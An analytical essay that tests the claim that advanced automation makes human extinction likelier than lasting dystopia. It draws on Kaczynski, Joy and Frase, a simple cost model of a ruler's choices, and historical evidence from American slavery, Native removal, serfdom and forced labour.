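# Whether advanced technology makes human extinction more likely than long-term dystopia

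## The claim, its premises and its terms

Writers on the long-run effects of technology tend to fear two outcomes most. Humanity might die out, or it might survive in a condition that most people would hate, under rulers nobody can remove. Some of these writers think extinction is much more likely. Their reasoning is mainly economic. Rulers have oppressed people because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, and a ruler with capable enough machines will not need people for any of that. Such a ruler would gain nothing by continuing to oppress people, and might either keep them in comfort, since that would cost little, or kill them.

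If the reasoning is sound, people who worry about the far future should worry mostly about extinction and little about permanent tyranny. Much of the reasoning can also be checked, because it depends on what powerful people want from those under them and what it costs to support them, and there is a good deal of historical evidence on both.

### Terms

*Extinction* here means the death of every human being, with no human descendants. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) expected our descendants to become a different species eventually, through genetic drift if nothing else, and thought that people might also engineer successors, some of them non-biological. They therefore counted any civilisation that traces back to the present population as "human civilization". This report likewise does not count a world of much-altered descendants as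 extinct. However, their definition is broad enough to include machines that had killed the people who built them, whereas this report considers humanity extinct if only such machines remain.

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including lasting dystopia. Truthdig's article on artificial general intelligence, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, distinguishes the technical sense of "existential risk" from a narrower colloquial one, which means only the end of the species. The difference matters for estimates of existential risk, which may cover lasting dystopia as well as extinction.

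A *long-term dystopia* is a state in which most people, or most beings that can suffer, live badly under others' power for many centuries with little chance of escape. An oppressive order can end because its rulers or their heirs reform it, or because it collapses through revolt, defeat or bankruptcy. It counts as long-term only if it resists both. Suppose that in each decade an order has a 5 per cent chance of ending through reform and a separate 5 per cent chance of ending through collapse. Its chance of lasting 500 years is then about 0.6 per cent. If the rulers prevent all reform but the risk of collapse stays the same, the chance rises only to about 8 per cent. For an even chance of lasting 500 years, the combined risk has to fall to about 1.4 per cent a decade. Very few regimes have been nearly that secure. Collapse counts as an escape only if it brings relief, which it does not if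 an equally bad tyranny follows. *Lock-in* is the point at which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes permanent in practice.

Dystopia is easy to overlook in general surveys of the future. Baum and colleagues sort long-term futures into four classes: continuation of something like the present, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion into space. An oppressive order could fall into any of them. Their illustrative curves track the total size of civilisation, so an empire of serfs spread over several planets would look like a success. They warn that a plot of averages, or of inequality, might look different. They also think it unlikely that anything like the present will persist into the distant future, since even ordinary trends, compounded over centuries, produce a very different world. This is a difficulty for dystopias too, because somebody has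 to maintain them as everything around them changes.

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. S-risks and long-term dystopias only partly overlap. A miserable regime confined to one planet for 500 years might not cause suffering on that scale. A future with a vast and mostly happy population could, without any existential catastrophe, if an enormous number of its inhabitants were wretched.

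Finally, *broad benefit* is an outcome in which nearly everyone shares in the wealth and security that technology makes possible.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that extinction is more probable than long-term dystopia compares two probabilities and leaves open how likely other outcomes are. The *two-way split* is the much bolder claim that futures with advanced technology are either very good or end in extinction, with little in between. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, and the same argument is usually used for both, but a person can consistently accept either one and reject the other.

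Suppose one forecaster assigns 3 per cent to extinction, 1 per cent to long-term dystopia, 36 per cent to broad benefit and 60 per cent to worlds that are neither splendid nor terrible, with rich and poor much as they are today. She thinks extinction is three times as likely as dystopia but rejects the two-way split between splendid and terrible outcomes. Another forecaster assigns 94 per cent to broad benefit, 3 per cent to dystopia, 2 per cent to extinction and 1 per cent to everything else. He nearly accepts the split but thinks dystopia is more likely than extinction.

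Different evidence bears on each claim. A population that lives comfortably for generations without political freedom is a problem for the two-way split, and hardly touches the comparison between extinction and dystopia. To upset the comparison one needs reasons to think that severe oppression could last for centuries. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's assumption that outcomes fall into two broad categories, which critics dispute, is a relative of the split.)

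### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rulers oppress people in order to extract work, taxes and soldiers from them.
2. Advanced automation makes all of these worthless to a ruler, because machines do the work, generate the revenue and fight the wars.
3. A ruler who no longer needs people in these ways will either support them, which costs little in a rich world, or remove them.
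4. No other motive sustains oppression for long.

Lasting dystopia is therefore improbable, and the future belongs to broad benefit or to extinction.

Automation brings about *economic redundancy*. People are economically redundant when their work is worth less to those in power than it costs to keep them. A worker whose output has not changed can therefore become redundant if food or guards become more expensive.

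The premise that rulers oppress for gain and the premise about other motives are both generalisations about history, but they concern different stages. An institution may begin in order to produce a crop and continue because it gives its owners standing, long after the crop has stopped being profitable. The premise about automation is a forecast, and it has to be a strong one. If machines replace nine workers in ten, the ruler still needs the tenth and may press that worker harder than before.

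The third step is the weakest. "Support" can mean a generous share of the new wealth or just basic food and shelter, and only the generous share counts as broad benefit. "Removal" also need not mean extinction. A ruler who kills or starves the population would survive, presumably along with family, friends and allies, and their descendants might repopulate the world. This would be one of the worst crimes imaginable, but by the definitions above it would not be extinction. To get from removal to extinction, the argument needs another premise, perhaps that the method of killing also kills those who use it, or that the ruler is not human.

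### Kaczynski, Joy and Frase

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people in a long bombing campaign, set out much of this reasoning in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (The Washington Post, 1995). He asked readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and that people might then let the machines make all the decisions. He declined to guess how such machines would behave. But he thought people could come to depend on them without anyone choosing it, because their decisions would keep turning out better than human ones, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

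Kaczynski argued that if people do keep control, a tiny elite will control the large systems. It will have better techniques than any earlier elite for managing the masses and will no longer need their work. A ruthless elite may exterminate them. A humane one may use propaganda or biological means to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity dies out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may instead act as good shepherds, meeting everyone's physical needs, supplying hobbies, and "treating" anyone who is dissatisfied. Kaczynski expected that people in such a society would need psychological or biological engineering to bear its pointlessness. He wrote that they might be happy but would not be free, and he compared them to domestic animals.

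Kaczynski's account includes the full redundancy premise and the choice between support and removal, but costs play almost no part in it. The outcome depends on the elite's temperament, the kind of non-economic motive that the four-premise argument has to set aside. The elite survives in both the version where it exterminates everyone else and the version where it reduces their births, so neither is extinction. The shepherded society fits neither side of the two-way split. Its members are secure, well fed and perhaps content, but they live permanently under other people's power, with their characters altered to suit. Whether they "live badly" depends on how much freedom matters to a good life, and Kaczynski thought it was nearly all that mattered.

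Kaczynski also considered what happens if artificial intelligence fails and human work remains necessary. In that case he expected a growing surplus of less able workers and ever heavier demands on those still employed, who would have to be more docile and more specialised. He granted that other scenarios were possible but said he could envision no plausible ones that were more palatable. That last judgement is somewhat less credible because he was writing to persuade people to destroy industrial society, and a plausible good outcome under advanced technology would have weakened his case.

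The passage reached a different readership when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy's main worry was destructive self-replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified this as his thesis and reported that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski extract. He thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, because nobody would need a massive research facility to develop them. Joy is nevertheless sometimes taken as a spokesman for the view that elites will dispose of superfluous workers.

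This route to extinction does not depend on people becoming redundant, but it suggests one way that removing a population could lead to extinction. The Register lists among Joy's fears the use of nanotechnology against particular regions or genetically distinct populations and, at worst, the destruction of the whole biosphere by machines that copy themselves without limit. A ruler who used a self-replicating weapon to remove an unwanted population might not be able to stop it from spreading further. Joy's fears provide a mechanism, but they are not evidence that a ruler would be so reckless.

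The most systematic early treatment is *Four Futures*, an essay that the left-wing American writer Peter Frase published in 2011 and expanded into a book in 2016. Frase assumed that automation would eventually remove the need for human labour, and asked what sort of society would follow. His answer depends on whether energy and resources are plentiful or scarce, and on whether people live as equals or under an elite.

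| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

In Frase's communism, people do only the work they find fulfilling. In his socialism, they still do not have to work, but a government has to ration the resources that the machines consume. Only his other two futures, which are hierarchical, matter here.

Under rentism, machines can make nearly anything at almost no cost, but a small class owns the patents and copyrights on what they make, and everyone else pays a fee for each use. Frase recognised that such an economy would be dysfunctional. People need money to pay the fees, but there is little paid work apart from design, marketing, litigation and what the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call "guard labour", the work of enforcing property claims. Machines could take over much of that work too. Frase suggests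 two reasons why the owners might still maintain the system. Each owner may lack some of the licences needed to live and have to earn fees to pay for them. The owners might also want to preserve their power over other people for its own sake, for example by hiring crowds of unneeded servants as a mark of status. A review of the book in the New Statesman quotes Frase as saying that for many powerful people, power over others is "its own reward".

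Frase therefore rejects the premise that no other motive sustains oppression, and the two-way split that depends on it. In an interview with Karlin about the book, in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he described rentism as his answer to futurists who think that technology leads automatically to a life of leisure. But he did not claim that rentism would be permanent. In the essay, he wrote that it can persist "only so long as most people accept the legitimacy of its governing hierarchy". That hierarchy outlives the need for labour, but he left open whether it could last for centuries.

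Exterminism arises when there is an elite and not enough for everyone. Frase began with the observation that bosses and workers under capitalism fight each other but also depend on each other. Automation ends the bosses' dependence on workers. The poor are then "merely a danger and an inconvenience", as Szetela (2020) quotes from the book in *Book Review*. The elite can buy them off with welfare, but Frase expected each concession to encourage further demands. It can also retreat behind walls and drones, but the danger remains outside. He considered both strategies unstable and thought they could eventually lead to a war of the rich against the poor. In the interview with Karlin, he also allowed for a slower process in which the people the elite no longer needs die of "malign neglect", through epidemics, disasters and resource wars that nobody tries to prevent.

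The rich survive in this future too, so exterminism is mass killing, not extinction. Frase's argument also depends heavily on scarcity and fear, and he did not argue that elites kill people simply because those people have stopped being useful. Szetela reports that Frase was not interested in which future is most likely and expected some combination of all four.

The computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis (2018), writing in *Viewpoint*, drew these writers together and disagreed with them. He accepted that there is a case for exterminism once machines match human intelligence and versatility and cost less to reproduce than people do, but he expected people to work more until then. As evidence, he cited labourers who had worked about 180 days a year, 11 hours a day, before the industrial revolution and worked a 69-hour week nearly all year round after its first phase, a rise from roughly 2,000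 hours a year to perhaps 3,500. He argued that as long as machines compete with people without fully replacing them, people respond by working longer hours for lower pay.

The historical evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. By his own account, working hours fell from 1870 until about 1980, and data on the earlier period are scarce. His guess that human-like machines were at least a century away also looks far too cautious now. The point about the interval still holds. People may be exploited more harshly before they become redundant, and if lock-in happened during that period, the exploitation would persist.

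### The ruler's comparison

These writers all describe a choice between oppressing people, keeping them comfortable and eliminating them, but none of them compares the costs side by side. This reference does so with a deliberately crude device of its own, the *ruler's comparison*.

A ruler has three options. Oppressing a population yields what it produces (*y*), less its upkeep (*u*) and the cost of guarding it (*g*). Supporting it as a free population costs the support itself (*s*) and whatever threat free people pose to the ruler (*f*). Removing it costs *k*, which covers the expense of killing or expelling people, their resistance, and any retaliation from outside. So:

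- oppressing yields *y* − *u* − *g*;
- supporting yields −*s* − *f*;
- removing yields −*k*.

One adds to each of these any feeling, such as pleasure in domination, pity or religious duty, that the ruler has about the option apart from its drawbacks. All the quantities cover the same period and use the same arbitrary units.

The examples start with *y* = 10, *u* = 3, *g* = 2, *s* = 3, *f* = 0, *k* = 8 and the non-economic motives at zero, then change one or two numbers at a time.

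| Case | Oppress | Support | Remove | Best for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People produce a great deal (*y* = 10) | 5 | −3 | −8 | Oppress |
| Machines replace them (*y* = 0) | −5 | −3 | −8 | Support |
| The same, but removal is cheap (*y* = 0, *k* = 1) | −5 | −3 | −1 | Remove |
| The same, but removal is costly and free people are a threat (*y* = 0, *k* = 8, *f* = 4) | −5 | −7 | −8 | Oppress |

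The people produce nothing in any of the last three rows, yet the outcome differs in each. It depends on how hard they are to remove and how dangerous they would be if free. The bottom row is the difficult case for the four-premise argument, because the ruler gains nothing else from oppression but still prefers it as the easiest form of protection.

The argument has a problem even when production is above zero. With the original numbers, keeping people under oppression costs 5, so they are redundant as soon as *y* drops below 5. Yet oppression remains better for the ruler than support until *y* drops below 2. At *y* = 4, the population is a net loss to the ruler, who still oppresses it because freeing and supporting it would lose more.

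A ruler's motives can change the choice in either direction. In the second row, support is best by a margin of 2, so a ruler who values domination at more than 2 chooses oppression instead. Frase's rich man, who keeps servants he doesn't need, is an example. In the third row, removal beats support by 2, so a ruler who values avoiding mass killing at more than 2 supports the population instead. Kaczynski's ruthless and soft-hearted elites may face the same costs and differ only in their motives.

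Frase's exterminism also fits the scheme. He thought that buying people off would increase the threat from them and that walling them off would become harder to sustain, so *f* and *g* both rise. With *y* = 0 and removal at 8, removal becomes the ruler's best option once *f* and *g* are both above 5, but not if only one of them rises.

The ruler's time horizon also matters, because upkeep, guarding and support recur, whereas the cost of removal falls mostly at the start. Suppose the ruler in the second row looks three times as far ahead. Oppression then costs 15 and support 9, while removal still costs 8, making it the least costly option. On costs alone, a more patient ruler is therefore more dangerous to people who produce nothing. Growing wealth has the opposite effect, since *s* may become trivial beside everything else the ruler owns, and even a slight distaste for killing would then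 outweigh it.

Neglect has no separate line because it amounts to support at almost no cost if the people a ruler abandons can feed themselves, and to removal with a low *k* if they cannot. Samothrakis observed that a large part of humanity can no longer live by farming, or no longer wishes to, so removal is the more realistic reading for an urban population.

The device has obvious limits. It treats the ruler as a single person with settled preferences, when real ruling groups quarrel, and one member may profit from an arrangement that costs the rest. It also leaves out what the population does for itself, except as a threat or a guarding bill. Nobody can measure most of these quantities with any precision. Their direction of change is often clear enough, though, and that is what the historical cases can show. Each case that follows answers the same four questions:

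1. What did the powerful want from the people (or animals) under them? The answer covers *y*, and also any motive besides gain.
2. What did keeping them cost, in upkeep, guarding and danger, and what would it have cost to free or remove them?
3. What changed when the technology changed?
4. How long did the arrangement last, and did it end by reform, by collapse, or not at all?

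## Slavery and removal in North America

In the American South of the 1830s, white planters and officials pursued two opposite policies at once. They bought, sold and guarded enslaved Black workers and hunted runaways. They also forced the Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole nations west across the Mississippi and hunted down those who stayed. The technology was the same in both cases, and very often the land was too, since planters brought enslaved workers to fields that Native people had just lost. This makes the South a good place to study why people in power oppress some groups and remove others.

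### Labour and land

Many historians now start from an explanation based on what the colonists wanted. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers came for land and the people already living on it were in their way. He called the result a logic of elimination, by which settlers dissolve Native societies and build a new one on the cleared land. Elimination in this sense includes killing, expulsion, confinement to reserves and forced assimilation. Wolfe distinguished it from genocide, although he thought it had sometimes taken that form. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism*, he described assimilation as a way of getting rid of Native people "by converting them into settlers".

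Whites had an interest in a growing enslaved population and a shrinking Native one. A child born to an enslaved mother added to her owner's property, whereas a child born into a Native nation added a person with a claim to the land. Wolfe saw this contrast in American rules about race. Whites classed anyone with a known African ancestor as Black, which kept the enslaved class as large as possible. Officials often recognised people as Indian only if enough of their ancestry was Native, so intermarriage gradually reduced the number of people who could make a claim. The ruler's comparison leaves out the land, which here made removal a source of income as well as a cost.

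Native people could be productive and still lose their homes. By 1830 the Cherokee had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper, and their richest families owned Black slaves. But settlers in Georgia received almost none of what the Cherokee produced, so they had no economic need for even a prosperous Cherokee farmer. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and in 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained. The government forced roughly 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

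The match between labour and slavery, and between land and removal, is far from perfect. The historian Alan Gallay estimated that traders in the Carolina colony dealt in 24,000 to 51,000 Native captives between 1670 and 1715, most of whom other Native groups had seized in raids. About a quarter of the colony's slaves were Native in 1708. In California, an 1850 law allowed settlers to take Native children as "apprentices" and courts to hire out Native adults convicted of vagrancy. After settlers invaded Yuki lands there in the mid-1850s, the Yuki population fell from perhaps 12,000 to no more than 300 in about ten years.

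Cases like these led Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, to reject the idea that elimination distinguishes settler colonialism from other kinds of colonialism. He argued that settlers have both exploited and eliminated Native people, and have sometimes moved from one to the other. In his view, settler societies are distinctive because settlers jointly dispossess Native people and then fight among themselves over the proceeds.

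Englert's objection weakens Wolfe's classification more than it weakens the economic reasoning behind it. If treatment depends on what the powerful want, it should change when their wants change, and in the Southeast it did. In the eighteenth century, British merchants relied on Creek and Cherokee hunters for deerskins, which were among the region's main exports, so driving the hunters away would have ruined the merchants' business. By the early nineteenth century, deer were scarce and the trade had shrunk, while cotton had made the hunting grounds valuable. White Georgians now wanted the land badly and had little use for the hunters.

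The treatment of free Black people supports the same conclusion. In 1806 Virginia's legislature ordered newly freed slaves to leave the state within a year or risk being enslaved again. A decade later a group of prominent whites, including slaveholders, founded the American Colonization Society to send free Black people to Africa. Many whites therefore wanted Black workers to stay only as long as somebody owned them, and saw them as a danger once they were free. But the society sent only some 12,000 people before the Civil War, and in 1860 nearly half a million free Black people lived in the United States. Because transport was expensive and most free Black people refused to go, whites who would have preferred removal settled for harsh laws.

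Removal was also difficult when its victims could fight back. The war to expel the Seminoles from Florida lasted from 1835 to 1842, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in it, most of them from disease. The government then gave up, leaving a few hundred Seminoles in the swamps, on land that few settlers wanted.

Native people as a whole survived removal, although particular peoples did not. The census counted about 240,000 Native Americans in 1900, close to the lowest figure on record, and the number has since grown many times over. Once settlers had the land, they gained much less by pursuing the survivors. The loss of the land, however, was nearly permanent. If a ruler removes people to get something they occupy, the killing may stop when he has it, and a model that treats the people only as a running expense leaves out this possibility.

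### Why owners forced people to work

Employers who want labour usually hire it, so wanting labour does not by itself explain slavery. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar drew on Russian history and tried to work out when hiring would fail to give landowners what they wanted. Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government in Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates to live on. But Russia had plenty of land, and it acquired more by conquering the Volga region. Peasants moved there for better soil and to escape taxes and raids. Landowners competed for those who remained, because an estate without peasants earned nothing. The soldiers pressed the government for help, and it gradually abolished the peasants' right to move.

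Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three. If good land is free to anyone who wants to farm it, and a family needs little capital to start, nobody will work for a landowner for less than he could earn on his own farm. Competition then pushes the wage up to the full value of what the worker adds, leaving the landowner nothing to live on. A class of landowners who do not work can therefore survive only if land becomes scarce or workers lose the freedom to leave.

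| Free land | Free peasants | Non-working landowners | Domar's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The American North |
| Yes | No | Yes | Russia after about 1650; the American South |
| No | Yes | Yes | Western Europe around 1300 |

This strong version ignores capital and differences in land quality. When Domar included them, he allowed for an occasional estate that hired its workers, but not for a large landowning class.

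He wrote that the American South fitted the hypothesis with "such embarrassing simplicity" that he wondered whether the hypothesis was needed. The South had vast stretches of fertile land in a warm climate, suitable for valuable crops, and hardly anyone to work them for wages. He was more puzzled that the North did not use more slaves. He found it hard to believe that they could not have worked on northern farms, since slaves in the South also grew food and practised crafts, and most slave owners there had very few slaves. He tentatively suggested that southern owners could use slaves for more of the year.

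Domar's difficulty with the North reflects a weakness he admitted, which is that his model does not predict whether a government will help to hold workers in place. Without that help, free land leads to free farmers. The Black Death of 1348 made labour scarce in England, yet serfdom did not return there. Domar guessed that the landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners and so had reason to favour free movement.

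Domar was more definite about how slavery ends. He pointed out that an owner compares the extra output of a free worker with the extra cost of paying one, so free workers will not necessarily drive out slavery by being better motivated and producing more, as many people had assumed. If a free worker produces 12 and earns a wage of 9, while a slave produces 10 and costs 3 to keep, the owner makes 3 from the free worker and 7 from the slave. If technology then improves so that the free worker produces 20 for a wage of 15, and the slave produces 14 and still costs 3, the owner's profit rises to 5 on the free worker and 11 on the slave. Better technology has made slavery more attractive to the owner, because competition raised the free worker's wage while the cost of keeping a slave stayed the same.

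Domar thought slavery was more certain to end in a society that makes no technical progress. Population grows until an extra worker produces barely enough to live on. A free labourer then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so owners gain nothing from slavery. Land is now scarce, and its owners can live on rents. The former slaves "become free provided they stay poor", because hunger makes them work without coercion. Such a society doesn't fit the two-way split well, because its people are free and useful to the rich but still miserable.

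Domar also noted that owners might keep slaves for prestige after they stopped being profitable. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's social position depends on how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owns, and the writers seldom mention his acreage. Domar thought this custom had probably outlasted the labour shortage that caused it. His evidence is literary, but it supports those who doubt that oppression ends as soon as it becomes unprofitable.

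### Scarce workers and their alternatives

The Black Death is an obvious problem for the theory that scarce labour leads to coercion. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, a rival group of historians held that the plague had weakened serfdom because peasants could leave for empty holdings elsewhere. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which scarce labour encourages coercion but also weakens it by giving workers better alternatives.

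In the model, an employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for guards, seized identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusal worse for the worker. He also offers the worker a job with a reward if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she gets what she could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer does to her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely.

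An employer who makes refusal worse for the worker can offer her a smaller reward for success. Suppose a given amount of coercion lets him cut that reward by 2. If she succeeds half the time, he saves 1 on average. If she works harder and succeeds four times in five, he saves 1.6. Coercion is therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort, and more valuable output leads to more coercion. In this model, a forced worker does better under a less productive master, and a market in slaves makes slaves worse off because it moves them to more productive owners. Researchers who study free labour markets usually find that workers gain from a productive employer.

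Good alternatives protect a worker from coercion. If she could earn more elsewhere, the employer has to pay her more when she succeeds, so he asks for less effort and spends less on force. But alternatives are worth little if the next employer also uses force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that some runaways fall into the hands of another coercive employer. Each unit of coercion in the economy lowers the value of escape by one unit if half of them do, and by nine units if nine in ten do. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 lowered the value of escape in this way by obliging officials in free states to help return runaways. The model may also explain why Carolina's traders shipped many of their Native captives to the Caribbean, since a captive with relatives a few days' walk away had somewhere to escape to.

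Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises what they can earn elsewhere, which discourages it. If a plague adds 5 to the value of a worker's output and 3 to what she can earn elsewhere, coercion increases, and if the figures are reversed, it falls. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggested that workers' alternatives improved more in western Europe than in eastern Europe after the Black Death. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers were paying well for grain, so eastern lords had more to gain from forcing people to work.

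This reading is plausible, but it is a weak test because both episodes were already well known. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) ran a harder test within a single serf society. Using 1757 records from some 11,000 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, they found that on balance lords extracted more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to workers, which supports Domar. Studying one society under one set of laws avoided much of the political variation that confuses comparisons between countries. But their result concerns how heavily lords used existing serfdom, and does little to explain why Bohemia had serfs at all. They also acknowledged that politics and other conditions affected coercion. Pastore (1990) reached a similarly mixed verdict in an earlier test, *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights on Labor Resources*. Pastore accepted that scarce labour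 and abundant land contributed to slavery and serfdom, but thought Domar had misjudged the roles of governments, private owners and population.

### What the cotton gin did

The four-premise argument assumes that machines make forced workers less useful. The best-known machine in the history of American slavery had the opposite effect.

Most of the South could grow only short-staple cotton, whose seeds cling to the fibre. Cleaning a pound by hand took about a day, so planters could not sell it profitably in large amounts. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 pulled the fibre through a screen too narrow for the seeds, and even a small model could clean around fifty pounds a day. The gin did not speed up planting, weeding or picking.

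Suppose a given quantity of cotton needs 10 days of field work and 40 days of cleaning, and the gin cuts the cleaning to 1 day. If planters sell the same amount as before, they need 11 days of labour instead of 50. But the gin also makes cotton much cheaper to produce, and if sales grow twentyfold, planters need 220 days of labour, 200 of them for field work, which the gin cannot do. Actual sales grew much more than this. American growers produced a few thousand bales in 1790 and about four million in 1860, most of them for the new mechanised textile mills of Britain and New England.

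The federal census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and about 3.95 million in 1860. The gin did not cause all of that increase, and the enslaved population might have grown a good deal without cotton. The growth averaged about 2.5 per cent a year and came mainly from births, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. The free population grew even faster, so the enslaved share of the American population fell from about 18 per cent to about 13 per cent.

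The gin's effect is clearer in what owners did with the people they held. In the 1780s tobacco was exhausting the soil of Virginia and Maryland, and some planters there were freeing their slaves. After the cotton boom began, an owner with more workers than he needed could sell them to the cotton states. Before the Civil War, traders and migrating planters moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to the newer ones, breaking up many families. Domar noted that people who raised slaves for sale did especially well when land was abundant, because births could never keep up with demand. He judged that the gin had made slavery much more profitable, and he found no good evidence that slavery was dying out by 1860.

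By 1860, freeing the slaves would have cost their owners around 3 billion dollars, the market value of all enslaved people in the United States. This was more than the value of the country's railways and factories together. Slave prices depended on what buyers expected slaves to produce, so any invention that raised the demand for cotton also raised the cost of emancipation.

The cotton gin also increased the demand for land. Much of the best soil for cotton lay in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, on territory that belonged to the Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw. A machine that saved labour in one task therefore strengthened both slavery and removal, because it made it more profitable to keep Black workers enslaved and to force Native people off their land.

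Slavery in British North America and the United States lasted for about 250 years. Northern legislatures abolished it, mostly where it had never been central to the economy. In the South it ended in 1865 because the slaveholding states had lost a war. Machines had not made slave labour obsolete, and landowners soon began using debt, vagrancy laws and convict labour to coerce freed people.

The cotton gin differs from full automation because it left so much work for people. A closer parallel is Domar's example of medieval English landowners who switched from crops to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers. He suspected that this created surplus labour and might have helped serfs to become free, but he could not make the dates fit. English wool exports fell by more than a quarter between 1350 and 1400, when his theory required them to rise. Sheep had displaced many villagers by the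 sixteenth century, but they were already free and lost their livelihoods.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests why the extent of automation matters. An employer uses force only if the worker's effort is worth having, so full automation would leave him no reason to spend on guns. But if machines could do every job but one, the workers in that job might produce something valuable and have no other job to go to, and in the model both conditions increase coercion.

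The mechanization of cotton farming was a partial test of what happens to coerced workers when they are no longer needed. Mechanical pickers spread across the South after the Second World War, and by about 1970 they harvested nearly all of the American crop. Landlords had used debt for decades to keep Black sharecroppers on the land, and many now told them to leave. Several million Black southerners moved to cities between 1940 and 1970, some because they had lost their work and many for higher wages and to escape segregation. Landlords stopped coercing the workers they no longer needed, but neither supported nor killed them. They could abandon these workers because factories elsewhere were hiring and the national government provided some relief. If machines had taken the factory jobs as well, the displaced workers would have depended much more on the goodwill of people who had no use for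 them.

### Resources, labour and mass killing

If people become less safe when their work is worth little, mass killings should be more common where labour is unproductive. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when conflict leads to mass killing and compares the predictions with separate data on countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, labour productivity is low and institutions constrain how the resource money is shared.

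The condition about sharing is the least intuitive of these. In an invented example, a government represents a majority of 6 million people and faces a minority of 4 million. Oil brings in 10 billion dollars a year, and the constitution requires the government to share it equally per head, so the minority gets 4 billion. If the government killed half the minority, the survivors would make up a quarter of the population and would receive 2.5 billion, leaving the majority 1.5 billion a year better off.

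But the government would lose the taxes of the 2 million dead. If each of them had paid 100 dollars a year, it would lose 200 million, far less than it gained from the killing. If each had paid 1,000 dollars, it would lose 2 billion, which is more than it gained. Productive people are safer in this calculation because the government wants their taxes. If the government were free to keep all the oil money from the start, it would gain nothing from the killing, however unproductive the minority was. A rule meant to protect the minority can therefore endanger it if nothing else restrains the government.

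Esteban and colleagues reported that their data confirmed the importance of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds, along with other key factors in the model. The finding on resources is probably more informative than the one on labour productivity, because geology determines where deposits are. Labour productivity is harder to interpret because countries where workers produce little also tend to be poor, badly governed and prone to civil war, and each of these could lead to mass killing in a different way. Statistical analysis can adjust for some of these differences, but probably not all.

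The results also describe tendencies, and some of the worst killings don't fit them. Nazi Germany murdered Jewish workers during the Second World War while it was desperately short of labour, because its leaders cared more about killing Jews than about using their labour. Every government in the data also needed most of its own population to work, pay taxes and fight. The study is evidence that low productivity puts a group at greater risk within such societies, but its data include nothing close to a ruler who needed nobody.

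The removal of the Native nations fits the pattern fairly well, with land as the resource. The people who wanted the land gained little from the labour of those who lived on it, and treaties obliged the government to respect Native ownership unless a nation ceded its land. American officials responded by using bribery and threats to get new treaties, and by dealing with factions that did not represent their nations. Frase's exterminism depends more on scarcity and fear than on the value of a resource, so it would need other evidence.

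### Forced labour today

Forced labour is illegal almost everywhere but still common. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, and two partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Private employers held 17.3 million of them in work such as farming, construction, fishing and domestic service. Another 6.3 million were victims of forced commercial sexual exploitation, and governments imposed forced labour on 3.9 million.

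Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote an older ILO estimate of 12.3 million people in forced labour. The ILO's 2021 estimate is more than twice as high, but this does not show that forced labour has more than doubled, because the older estimate relied on reported cases and the later one mainly on household surveys. Private employers outside the sex industry accounted for a similar share of victims in both, at 66 per cent in the older estimate and about 63 per cent in 2021.

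Domar's hypothesis explains only part of this. Many victims come from places with too many workers for the available land, where he would have expected employers to hire free labour cheaply enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a better explanation, which is that workers with poor alternatives are easier to coerce. They note that many forced workers accept what sounds like a good job and learn the real conditions only when they reach the plantation or mine and cannot leave. A migrant whose employer has taken her passport may have no legal way to work for anyone else, even in a rich country. According to the ILO, more than half of all forced labour takes place in upper-middle-income and high-income countries.

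They also expect coercion to be most common in work that requires effort but little skill. In their model, workers avoid learning skills that only a coercive employer can use, because he coerces them more as they become more productive for him. This fits the figures, in which farm work and construction are prominent. Existing machines could do many of these tasks, but an employer will not buy a machine while a person under threat costs him less. Cheaper machines could end some of this exploitation, provided the people they replaced had somewhere to go.

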